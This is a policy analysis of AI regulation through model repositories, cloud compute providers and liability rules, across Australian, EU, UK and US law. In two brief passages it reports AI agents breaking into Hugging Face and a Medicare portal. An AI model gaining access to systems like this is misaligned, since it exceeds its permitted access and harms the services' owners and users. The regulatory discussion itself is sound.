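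The Act leaves the detailed duties to other instruments. In April 2022 eSafety, the online safety regulator, asked the industry to draft its own codes. According to its *Explanatory Statement*, eSafety rejected the draft code for designated internet services in May 2023 because the safeguards were inadequate. It instead wrote a compulsory industry standard, *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024.

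Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that lets people generate realistic images on a home computer, came out four months after eSafety's first request. The regulator could therefore write rules for a technology that had barely existed when it began, without needing a new Act of Parliament. Ofcom could not do the same for Grok's private replies, because none of the categories in the UK's Online Safety Act covered them.

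The standard defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that "has a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and "allows end-users to upload machine learning models to the service". The second condition excludes a catalogue whose operator chooses every model.

eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes the requirements as "technology-neutral" because companies can choose how to achieve the required outcomes. That is a fair description of the methods, but the definition itself names a technology. Australia has combined a statute in general words, which should last, with an instrument that tells a particular kind of company what to do.

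The standard requires much less of developers. Companies that supply models for other businesses to build on fall into the lowest of eSafety's three risk tiers. They must provide certain documents on request and notify eSafety of new features that could significantly increase the risk of harmful output. A developer that runs its own chatbot can face stricter duties, unless its safeguards make the risk of pornographic or illegal output "immaterial".

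### What a platform has to do

Three sections of the standard contain most of the duties on model platforms:

- Section 13 covers the terms of use. Account holders must have taken appropriate steps to minimise the risk that each model they upload will generate child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. The terms must also let the platform restrict or remove a model and close the account. If the platform learns that someone has broken the rule on uploads, it must enforce its terms, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did.
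- Section 15 applies once the platform knows about abuse. It must remove such material from its service as soon as practicable. If it learns that someone has used a hosted model to make the material, it must take "appropriate action", which can include limiting access to the model.
- Section 28 covers reports from users. The platform must acknowledge a report promptly, investigate it unless it is frivolous, and tell the person the outcome. Users can report what a hosted model generated as well as what the platform stores.

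What is appropriate depends partly on the level of risk and the platform's scale and reach, so a hobbyist's site with ten models doesn't need the staff of a large repository. Unlike file-storage services, model platforms don't have to look for known abuse images, but they must have systems that "effectively" deter and disrupt attempts to use the platform for child exploitation or terrorist material.

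The duties specific to models cover only those two subjects. If a repository learns that one of its models has helped someone break into a bank's computers, section 15 does not require it to do anything. eSafety would struggle to add such a duty, because its powers come from an Act about harmful online material.

A second instrument covers content unsuitable for children, such as pornography, and also has a category for model platforms. It came into force on 9 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)*.

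### Is GitHub a model distribution platform?

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store and share code. The regulator eSafety told GitHub in emails from May and June 2025, which were later released by eSafety, that the website was a model distribution platform and was probably breaking the standard. GitHub's terms did not seem to require uploaders to reduce the risks of their models. It was also unclear whether GitHub acted when it learned that people had misused a model.

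eSafety's example was Stable Diffusion 1.5. Research indicated that people had used this version to create child abuse images, and that its training data had included such images. The original might have gone from GitHub, but eSafety understood that the same model, or one very like it, was still there.

GitHub replied that it was not designed to distribute models. It blocks ordinary files larger than about 100 megabytes, and its separate service for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 gigabytes, whereas many models take up several gigabytes. Users mainly post code and documentation, often with links to models stored elsewhere.

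On 5 June, eSafety answered that making models available need only be "a" purpose of the service, however minor. It said GitHub had that purpose because it offered GitHub Models, a catalogue of models for developers. It also said that users could upload a model by splitting it into several files or using the large-file service, and that GitHub being "ill-suited" to this did not matter because the definition depends on what a service allows.

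eSafety has the better argument about file size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up about 4 gigabytes, and an add-on that teaches it to draw a particular person can be smaller than 100 megabytes. GitHub's limits are a much bigger obstacle for frontier models. An open-weight model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes, or about 100 files at the highest limit.

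GitHub has a stronger argument about purpose. It pointed out that the catalogue was a separate feature with a small selection of models, and that users could not upload to it. eSafety had relied on the catalogue to show that GitHub met the first part of the definition and on the code repositories for the second part, which is valid only if the two count as a single service.

Under another rule in eSafety's standard, a service that fits several categories generally belongs in the one closest to its predominant purpose. GitHub mainly stores and manages code, so it might count as an "end-user managed hosting service", the category for file-storage sites. It would then avoid the duties specific to models but would have to look for known child abuse and terrorist material.

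GitHub also argued that it could not detect misuse of models it did not run. This is true of what people do on their own computers, but sections 13, 15 and 28 mostly require a platform to set terms, respond to what it learns and investigate reports. A platform can do these things without watching a model run. For example, GitHub already bans projects designed to create child abuse material, and it judges them by their configuration, marketing, documentation and links.

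The objection is stronger in two situations. If someone reports an abusive image without knowing which model made it, GitHub may have no way to find out. And a platform that cannot see how people use its models will find it hard to prove that its systems "effectively" disrupt abuse.

Finally, GitHub argued that it met the requirements for a social media service, which would put it outside the standard. eSafety (2026) released a November 2025 letter in which it told GitHub that it was not an "age-restricted social media platform", but the letter concerned Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which uses a different definition.

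eSafety does not appear to have announced how the dispute ended. The main terms of service that GitHub adopted in April 2026 still contain no rule about the steps uploaders must take for each model. Then GitHub (2026) closed GitHub Models on 30 July. Nothing in its announcement connects the closure with Australia, but eSafety has lost its clearest evidence on the first part of the definition. It would now have to show from the code repositories alone that making models available is one of GitHub's purposes.

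### Hugging Face changes its terms

Hugging Face, the repository that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, fits the definition much more easily because sharing models is its main business. In November 2025, eSafety announced that the company had changed its terms after eSafety had warned it repeatedly. Australians had downloaded models from platforms such as Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material, including images of real children and abuse survivors.

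Hugging Face's terms now require all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that models they upload will generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, from a user's report or its own checks, it must enforce the terms.

If it failed to do so, eSafety could ask a court for a penalty. The maximum for a company is 150,000 penalty units per contravention, or A$49.5 million at A$330 a unit. eSafety can also issue a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept an undertaking that courts can enforce, or seek an injunction. For repeated breaches that put the community at significant risk, it can ask the Federal Court to order a service to stop operating in Australia.

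eSafety got the change without going to court. The standard applies to a foreign service so far as it serves people in Australia, but Hugging Face changed its terms for every account holder. An Australian rule therefore altered a contract that people use worldwide, although an Australian judge had been unwilling to order X to remove a video worldwide.

### After someone has downloaded a model

In the same announcement, eSafety reported that a UK-based company had blocked access from Australia to its three "nudify" services after an official warning. These services turn ordinary photos into fake nude images, and Australians had been visiting them about 100,000 times a month.

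Hugging Face cannot cut off access to a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with a copy can post it on another site. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, took it down from Hugging Face in August 2024. Nine months later, eSafety was asking GitHub about copies on its site.

A platform can block exact copies of a model by their hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. But changing a single parameter produces a different hash, so the platform would need a more elaborate comparison to catch a slightly altered one.

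New terms are therefore most useful before a model spreads. They give a careful uploader a reason to check the training data and give the platform clear grounds for removing a model while few people have it. They do much less to stop someone who builds a model for abuse and is willing to break them.

### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no category for model platforms. Meyers and colleagues consider three existing ones and find problems with each:

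- A provider puts a model on the market. It would be odd to treat a platform as the provider of somebody else's model, especially if people can also get the model elsewhere. The platform could not perform many of a provider's duties either, such as documenting how the model was trained.
- A distributor makes an AI system available in the EU. Platforms generally offer models, which are only one part of a system.
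- A supplier provides a component for a high-risk system, and must agree in writing how it will share information and help the system's provider. This duty does not necessarily extend to the platform through which the component passes.

Suppose a vendor builds a triage assistant on an open-weight model from a repository, and a year later the model's developer finds that it often misreads children's symptoms. The repository may be the only company with a record of the download, but the AI Act does not clearly require it to warn the vendor.

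Meyers and colleagues see platforms as a good channel for news of serious incidents, security flaws and updates. They also think a platform's duties should depend partly on how much it selects and supervises the models it hosts, and that it would be strange to regulate a pure repository in the same way as a commercial catalogue.

### The EU's hosting exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act addresses some of the same issues in technology-neutral terms. It protects hosting services from liability for information that their users store, whether photos or models. A host keeps this protection if it does not know that the content is illegal, or if it acts quickly to remove the content or block access once it knows. It must also give people an easy way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report can count as knowledge. Governments cannot require a host to monitor everything it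 stores.

The exemption also depends on how involved the host is. In a 2011 case between L'Oréal and eBay, the CJEU held that an online marketplace loses its protection if it takes an active role, for example by helping sellers promote their offers. Hugging Face can probably rely on the exemption for models uploaded by unaffiliated users. Microsoft would have difficulty doing so for models it evaluates and sells under its own terms.

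It is harder to decide when a model is illegal content. A photograph of child abuse is clearly illegal content, but an image generator with many lawful uses usually is not, even if some people use it to make such pictures. Anyone who reports Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have to explain which law its publication breaks.

The Digital Services Act defines illegal content broadly enough to include information connected with an unlawful activity, such as the sale of banned products. A model that its developer published in breach of the AI Act might therefore count as illegal content. If courts accepted this reading, the AI Act would supply the detail that the general law lacks, much as eSafety's standard does in Australia. Legislatures can also ban particular models. In 2025 the UK government proposed making it a crime to possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images.

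### Section 230 in the United States

American platforms have stronger protection than European hosts, which can lose their exemption if they ignore a valid report. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Since a 1997 case against America Online, courts have generally applied this even when the service knew about the content.

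Whether Section 230 covers hosted models seems unsettled. App stores are probably the closest comparison. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred several claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet that Apple distributed through its App Store. A model repository can argue that weights, like an app, are information provided by someone else.

The argument for Section 230 immunity is weaker if the platform also runs the model. When a user types a request and the platform's computers return an image, a court could find that the platform helped create the image. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it was not meant to cover what generative AI produces. Section 230 also doesn't protect a company's own promises. In the Apple case, the court held that it did not bar claims about Apple's statements that its store was safe, although those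 claims failed for other reasons.

Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, and Congress has added some duties to remove content. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent within 48 hours of a valid request, but the Act does not cover the models used to make such images.

| Law | Does it cover a model repository? | When must the platform act? | Does it act before harm? | How can authorities enforce it? |
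|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian standard | Yes, if users can upload models | Terms and reporting tools at all times; further action once it knows of misuse | Partly | Court penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | No duty written for platforms | No | Little to enforce |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, as a host | Reporting tools at all times; removal once it knows of illegal content | Mostly not | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
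| US Section 230 | Probably | It creates no duty to remove models | No | Nothing to enforce; it blocks many civil claims |

### What a platform can and cannot do

A platform can remove a model from its own site, investigate reports and close accounts, but keeping a banned user out is harder. The Australian standard requires platforms to ensure that people whose accounts they have terminated do not get new ones. On GitHub, however, signing up requires only a valid email address, and giving a real name is optional. A platform could check the identity of everyone who uploads a model, though this would also end anonymity for legitimate researchers and hobbyists.

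A repository can label each model with its maker, the earlier model it came from, the tests its developer reports and the faults people have found. It can also email registered users who downloaded a faulty model, as a carmaker writes to owners about a recall. These emails would help a hospital that uses the model, but they would not stop someone from using it to make abuse images.

No repository could thoroughly test everything it holds. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and spending one hour on each would take about 1,000 people a full year. The company could start with the most popular models, but it still would not see what people did with them on their own machines. It also cannot retrain a faulty model for the developer.

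The most valuable check on an open-weight frontier model happens before the first download. A repository could refuse to list such a model until the developer publishes its safety tests, although the developer could still release the weights on its own website.

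## Companies that rent out computing power

A developer can publish a model without a repository, but it often has to rent the chips to train it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all rent out computing power and must already obey laws that do not mention AI. Those laws mostly require them to keep their services secure and running, not to know what their customers are training.

### Laws about outages and security

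On 20 October 2025, a fault at AWS data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of some British banks. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in 2021 that reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly (HM Treasury, 2024).

In 2023, the UK Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" to the financial system. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies. Their designations took effect on 13 July 2026. They must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the high-level principles for financial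 firms. Each year they must send regulators a self-assessment and meet them to discuss key risks, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

The regulators oversee only "the resilience of the services" that designated companies "provide to UK financial firms". Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that in January 2026 a parliamentary committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies by the end of the year. None of the first four companies designated is mainly a model developer like OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if the Treasury designated one, the regulators would check whether banks could rely on its service, not whether its next model was safe to release.

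The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) works in a similar way. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's three financial supervisory authorities used those registers to identify the most important suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the largest cloud companies, as Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports. One of the three authorities leads oversight of each supplier. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the supervisory staff at about 30, which is few for 19 companies of this size.

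The EU's NIS2 Directive covers far more companies, because it applies to most medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre providers, whoever their customers are. They must manage cyber risks and report significant incidents, which under the European Commission's detailed rules include a cloud service going down completely for more than 30 minutes. The directive doesn't require providers to report a customer for training a dangerous model if everything keeps working.

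Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data centres that mainly store or process data for governments or for other operators of critical infrastructure. A data centre used only to train models for a foreign developer might therefore fall outside the Act.

| Law | Which providers it covers | Main duties | Strongest sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU DORA | 19 designated suppliers to finance | Audits, inspections and incident reports | Daily fines of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover; authorities can tell banks to stop using a supplier |
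| EU NIS2 | Most medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre companies | Security measures; a first warning of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 | Fines that can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| UK critical third parties regime | Four designated companies | Six fundamental rules, detailed resilience rules and a yearly self-assessment | Public censure; limits on serving financial firms |
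| Australian critical infrastructure law | Data centres that mainly serve governments or critical infrastructure | A risk-management programme; incident reports within 12 or 72 hours | Civil penalties; government directions during a serious cyberattack |

These laws cover the big cloud companies and apply before harm occurs, and regulators can enforce their sanctions locally. However, AI development doesn't trigger them. They still help a little with frontier risks, because a data centre that keeps intruders out also protects the model weights stored there. Providers also have some duties regarding what their customers do. Heim and colleagues point out that laws on child abuse material and terrorism already require providers to report or restrict certain content.

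### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues made an early case in 2024 for a different kind of duty, with compute providers acting as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. They compare providers to airlines, which keep security plans, record their passengers, check identities and refuse to let some people board. A compute provider would have four jobs:

- Securing systems: it would protect weights and training methods from thieves, and protect widely used models from attacks that could interrupt essential services.
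- Keeping records: it would note which customers used how much computing power, so that investigators could trace a model after an incident.
- Verifying claims: it would check, for example, whether a customer had reported a training run that the law required it to report.
- Cutting off violators: it would refuse service to a developer without a required licence, or shut down a system that was spreading like a computer worm.

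Resilience law already requires compute providers to do much of the security work. But providers can verify and enforce compliance only if developers have rules to comply with, so Heim and colleagues present their scheme as an addition to such rules. California and the EU now have laws that identify developers partly by training compute, but neither law requires compute providers to check a developer's figures. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify major customers and assess whether those customers planned to train a model the bill covered. SB 53, which California later enacted, dropped that requirement.

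### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal about a large customer without opening any of its files:

- Identity: the provider knows who signed the contract, although a shell company can conceal who is really in charge.
- Payment: it knows who pays and how much.
- Chip-hours: it knows how many chips of each type the customer rented, and for how long. One chip running for one hour is one chip-hour.
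- Traffic patterns: during training, thousands of chips exchange data with one another almost constantly and send little to the outside world. A model that is answering the public's questions receives and sends a steady stream of small messages.

A company that rents out computing power normally cannot see the training data or the customer's code, so it has to guess what the customer is using the computing power for. For example, one training run could produce a weather model, while another with the same number of chip-hours could produce a model that helps people write malware.

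Reinforcement learning makes the traffic patterns harder to interpret. They look partly like ordinary use, because the model generates a huge number of answers, and partly like training, because the developer's software then adjusts the model's weights. A provider could mistake this stage for a busy chatbot, even though the model may gain its most worrying abilities during it.

Confidential computing might eventually let a developer prove that it had run a particular safety test without handing over its code. The chip keeps the customer's data encrypted so that even the provider cannot read it, but can produce a signed record of which program ran. Heim and colleagues say this needs more research before providers can offer it to verify such detailed claims.

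### How many chip-hours are in 10^26 operations?

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with just over 10^26 operations, enough to make it a frontier model under American state laws. It rents chips that can each perform about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

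On 100,000 chips, that takes 694 hours, or 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $139 million, so no provider could overlook a customer of this size.

The provider can still be unsure whether the run crossed the legal threshold, because its billing records contain the chip-hours but not how efficiently the customer used them. At 30% utilisation, 69 million chip-hours produce 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and at 50% they produce 1.25 × 10^26. To determine the total, the provider would need measurements from the hardware or figures from the customer.

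Suppose the developer divides the work equally among three providers. It could train on one provider's chips, save a copy of the partly trained model and continue on another's. The copy might be several terabytes, which a fast connection can transfer in a few hours. Each provider would see a customer using about 23 million chip-hours and couldn't tell whether that was a third of the training for a large model or all of the training for a smaller one.

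| | One provider | Three providers | Developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours that each outside provider can record | 69 million | 23 million | None |
| Operations that it could estimate | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | None |
| Above the EU threshold of 10^25? | Yes | Yes | No outside record |
| Above the American threshold of 10^26? | Just | No | No outside record |

A regulator could combine the three records if every provider had to report large customers well below the legal threshold and identify the company behind each account. American banks, which face a similar problem, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to break up a deposit to avoid the report. A law on computing power could similarly forbid developers from splitting a run to hide it.

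If the developer owns its data centre, no outside provider keeps records. Heim and colleagues count the developer as its own compute provider, but it would still be reporting on itself. The electricity company would notice 100,000 chips, because they need well over 100 megawatts, but it couldn't tell whether the chips were training a model or running one.

Even an outside provider may not be fully independent. Amazon rents chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, so it gains if Anthropic grows and might be reluctant to report it. Google also rents chips to Anthropic but competes with it, and might be too eager to report it. A regulator would therefore need its own power to inspect the records.

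### American rules since 2024

The United States came closest to adopting part of this scheme in January 2024, when the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies. A technology-neutral rule would have required American providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer with an account, whatever the customer used it for. A second rule, specific to AI, would have required them to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

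The duty to report depended on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. But President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI provisions in January 2025, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed, not enacted.

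Attention then moved from what customers train to which countries the customers come from. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but generally let them rent the same chips in another country. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), this encouraged data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East to build businesses on renting these chips to Chinese companies.

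The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce control such rentals directly. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but at the end of July the Senate had not yet voted on it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, supports the bill but warns that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report to Commerce suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

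A rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January also brought back know-your-customer checks as a condition of sale. Chinese buyers of certain American chips must screen remote users and block those who are not authorised.

The Commerce Department introduced its own rule without waiting for the Senate. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these customers are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

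The sponsors of the Senate bill had argued that Commerce lacked the authority to require licences for remote access, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The new rule avoids that problem by regulating the movement and use of the chips instead of treating a rental as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows but does not abandon Commerce's old position that renting out computing power is not an export.

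"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Commerce calculates a chip's score by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The chip in the example performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 16,000, so the limit is 750 chips. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, slightly below the EU's threshold for a single model. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

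The limit is therefore low enough to catch customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Linked data centres that work as a single whole count together, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by splitting one customer's chips among its own connected sites. Chips that a customer rents from unrelated providers do not appear to count together.

But the rule depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, not on what the customer trains. It covers a Chinese bank that rents 1,000 chips to detect fraud, but not a British company that rents 100,000 chips to train a model with dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS, 2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries, so it was never meant to make developers' safety practices visible.

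### Confidentiality and cost

The internet infrastructure industry strongly opposed the 2024 proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents the industry, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on people and businesses that value the privacy of their information. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred programmes in which providers deter abuse through good security practice, and it wanted the Commerce Department to write separate rules for identity checks and AI reporting.

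Heim and colleagues reply that providers need records only on their largest customers and already hold most of those records. A hospital that ran its triage assistant on eight rented chips all year would use about 70,000 chip-hours, a thousandth of the training run in the example, so a reporting rule could exempt it. But Commerce's proposal covered foreign customers of every size, and a provider cannot know which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger against that proposal than against a rule for the largest training runs.

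ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that Commerce's measures would not work. Someone who rents ten servers with a stolen credit card can probably also supply a stolen passport. It is much harder to deceive a provider about a $139 million contract, which usually takes months to negotiate and may require a new building.

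The cost of compliance also depends on where the limit is set. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) warns that controls on remote access could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have based on Commerce's old position for nearly twenty years. Only a handful of providers could supply 100,000 chips, so a limit at that level would affect only companies that can afford the checks. A limit of 750 chips affects many smaller companies, which have to find out who ultimately owns each large customer.

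### Moving abroad and training below the threshold

The rental business in Southeast Asia and the Middle East is good evidence that computing work moves to places with looser rules. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs several countries to adopt it. They also worry that foreign governments would hesitate to buy cloud services from American companies that report to the US government.

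The November rule partly prevents this kind of escape because it applies to American chips anywhere in the world. This works as long as customers have no good alternative to American chips. It also means one government sets the terms for data centres in countries that had no say in those terms.

Efficient training is a harder problem because it can keep a model below any threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers. The base model of DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic as before, that is 2.3 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported for the whole training process. The 100,000 chips in the example could do this in a day, and 750 chips could do it in about four months. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less computing power.

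A government could lower the threshold to catch more of these runs, but providers would then have to examine many more customers, most of them harmless, and the privacy objection would become stronger again. Records of chip-hours are best suited to checking the few developers that train the largest models. They would not have revealed the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, which resulted from the actions of finished or nearly finished models. For incidents like those, a provider would do better to watch for attack traffic leaving its network, as the Chamber's abuse-deterrence programmes might require.

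Cutting customers off could also conflict with resilience law. Financial regulators want a cloud company to keep serving banks, while an AI regulator might order it to stop running a model those banks depend on. Halting a training run is fairly safe because the developer can resume from its last saved copy, but switching off a model in use could leave a hospital without its triage assistant mid-shift. A law that made providers enforcers could deal with this by letting regulators stop training immediately but requiring them, except in an emergency, to give a released model's users time to switch.

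## How duties should be divided between developers, hosts and deployers

When a hospital's triage assistant harms a patient, the frontier developer, the host, the vendor and the hospital may each have been able to prevent it. Lawyers and economists have proposed several principles for deciding whose job it was:

- Control: the duty belongs to whoever can change the thing that causes the harm.
- Knowledge: it belongs to whoever can foresee the harm or would notice it first.
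- Lowest cost: it belongs to the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.
- Ability to pay: it belongs to whoever can compensate the victims or insure against the loss.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* also considers benefit, meaning who gains from the system.

These principles often favour different companies. The developer can retrain the model, but only the hospital sees what happens to the patient. A vendor with 12 employees might have been able to prevent an injury for a few thousand dollars, but it could not pay a $5 million judgment. If a court makes the richer developer pay instead, the patient gets the money but the vendor has less reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance for vendors, like the insurance drivers must have, would pay the patient and keep the duty on the vendor.

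The lowest-cost principle has the most support among lawyers, but Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, treat it only as a starting point. They imagine a user who relies on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the information. Reasonable people will disagree about who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein tentatively suggest that developers and deployers should bear the duty for unpredictable failures, and users for deliberate misuse. They also quote the medical law scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who concluded that when medical AI causes harm, neither the developer nor the hospital is quite the party that could have avoided it at the lowest cost.

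Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, used the principle to criticise an early version of New York's RAISE Act in *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?*, published on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog. He objected that the bill put every duty on developers, although the companies that adapt and use models can better judge risks in a particular setting. But he accepted that developers should test their models, block clearly unlawful output and give customers the information they need. He therefore disagrees with supporters of frontier laws mostly about what else developers should have to do.

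### Four faults at one hospital

Suppose the vendor adds a feature that suggests a first dose of painkiller, and 500 hospitals buy the product. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Fault | Who can change the cause? | Who would probably notice first? | Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a dose | Developer | Hospital | Developer or vendor |
| The hospital chooses a wrong setting | Hospital | Hospital | Usually the hospital |
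| The cloud service fails | Host | Host and hospital | Host for the failure, hospital for its effects |
| Someone steals the model's weights | Whoever stores them | Whoever stores them, if anyone | Whoever stores them |

The model suggests ten times the safe dose of morphine for a small child and cites a guideline that does not exist. If each of the 500 hospitals had to spend $200,000 testing for this flaw, together they would spend $100 million to find a problem they could not fix. The developer could fix it once for $5 million, which is cheaper than hospital testing if more than 25 hospitals use the product.

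A cheaper option might be for the vendor to spend $400,000 on a check that compares every suggested dose with a standard drug database and blocks the dangerous ones. But if 20 competing vendors built similar products on the same model and each paid for its own check, the total would be $8 million, more than the developer's fix. Which party is the least-cost avoider therefore depends on how many companies build on the model, which a legislature cannot know in advance.

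Putting the duty on a single company can also eliminate a useful second precaution. Suppose one vendor supplies all 500 hospitals, and the flaw would cause $80 million of harm if nobody acted. The developer's fix would prevent 80% of that harm, and the vendor's check would prevent 90% of the rest.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $80 million | $80 million |
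| Developer's fix only | $5 million | $16 million | $21 million |
| Vendor's check only | $0.4 million | $8 million | $8.4 million |
| Both | $5.4 million | $1.6 million | $7 million |

The total is lowest if both companies act. But if the law made only the vendor liable, the developer would have no direct financial reason to fix the model. Negligence law can do better in principle, because a court can consider separately whether each company failed to take a worthwhile precaution.

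The hospital's scales record children's weights in pounds, but its staff set the assistant to expect kilograms, so the suggested doses are 2.2 times too high. A hospital pharmacist could check the setting for $2,000, or $1 million across all 500 hospitals. Sending the developer's staff to each hospital at $50,000 a visit would cost $25 million, and they would need access to systems that hold patient records. The hospital should therefore usually be responsible for checking the setting. But if 100 hospitals make the same mistake, the settings screen is probably badly designed, and the vendor can fix it for every hospital.

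If a cloud failure stops the assistant for four hours on a Saturday night, only the host can repair its data centre, and it already has duties under laws such as the EU's NIS2 Directive. But whether nurses can still assess patients without the assistant depends on the hospital. A paper form and regular practice cost little, and they work whatever caused the failure.

**Stolen weights.** A thief copies the model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack a power company. The hospital could not have prevented this. Anyone who stores the weights should have a duty to secure them, because the developer may not control every copy. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, AWS keeps copies in accounts that developers cannot enter, so a duty on developers alone would not cover those copies. The duty also has to apply before a theft, because the damage could be more than either the developer or the host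 could pay for.

### Why sector regulators seldom reach developers

Health and finance regulators mostly have power over people and companies that work in their sector. A hospital needs a licence and a nurse has to register. A vendor selling a triage assistant needs approval for it if it counts as a medical device, which depends on the purpose the vendor gives it. A frontier developer that sells a general-purpose model usually doesn't give it a medical purpose, so the device regulator has no direct power over the developer. The regulator can ask the vendor how it chose and tested the model, but the vendor may not know how the developer trained it.

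In *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing concluded that the laws it administers probably needed only minor amendments. But it found a related gap, because some health products fell outside the medicines regulator's scope. The department suggested that the economy-wide AI guardrails, which the government later dropped, could help with those products.

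Almost everyone who responded to the department's consultation considered human oversight critical for patient safety. A health regulator can easily require hospitals to provide that oversight, but oversight is less useful against an error that looks plausible, especially if the nurse checking it has just seen 300 correct suggestions in a row.

Financial regulators usually hold a bank responsible for work it outsources. In 2011, for example, American banking regulators told banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets American regulators directly examine companies that perform certain services for banks. But neither this power nor British and EU oversight of cloud companies covers whether a frontier model is safe to release.

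Holding the deployer responsible worked better when AI systems had one task. A bank testing a credit-scoring system could set aside 10,000 old loans whose outcomes it knew, have the system predict those outcomes, and count the errors. Wang and colleagues identify three advantages of this kind of test: it has a clear target, it covers the uses the system was built for, and another examiner can repeat it.

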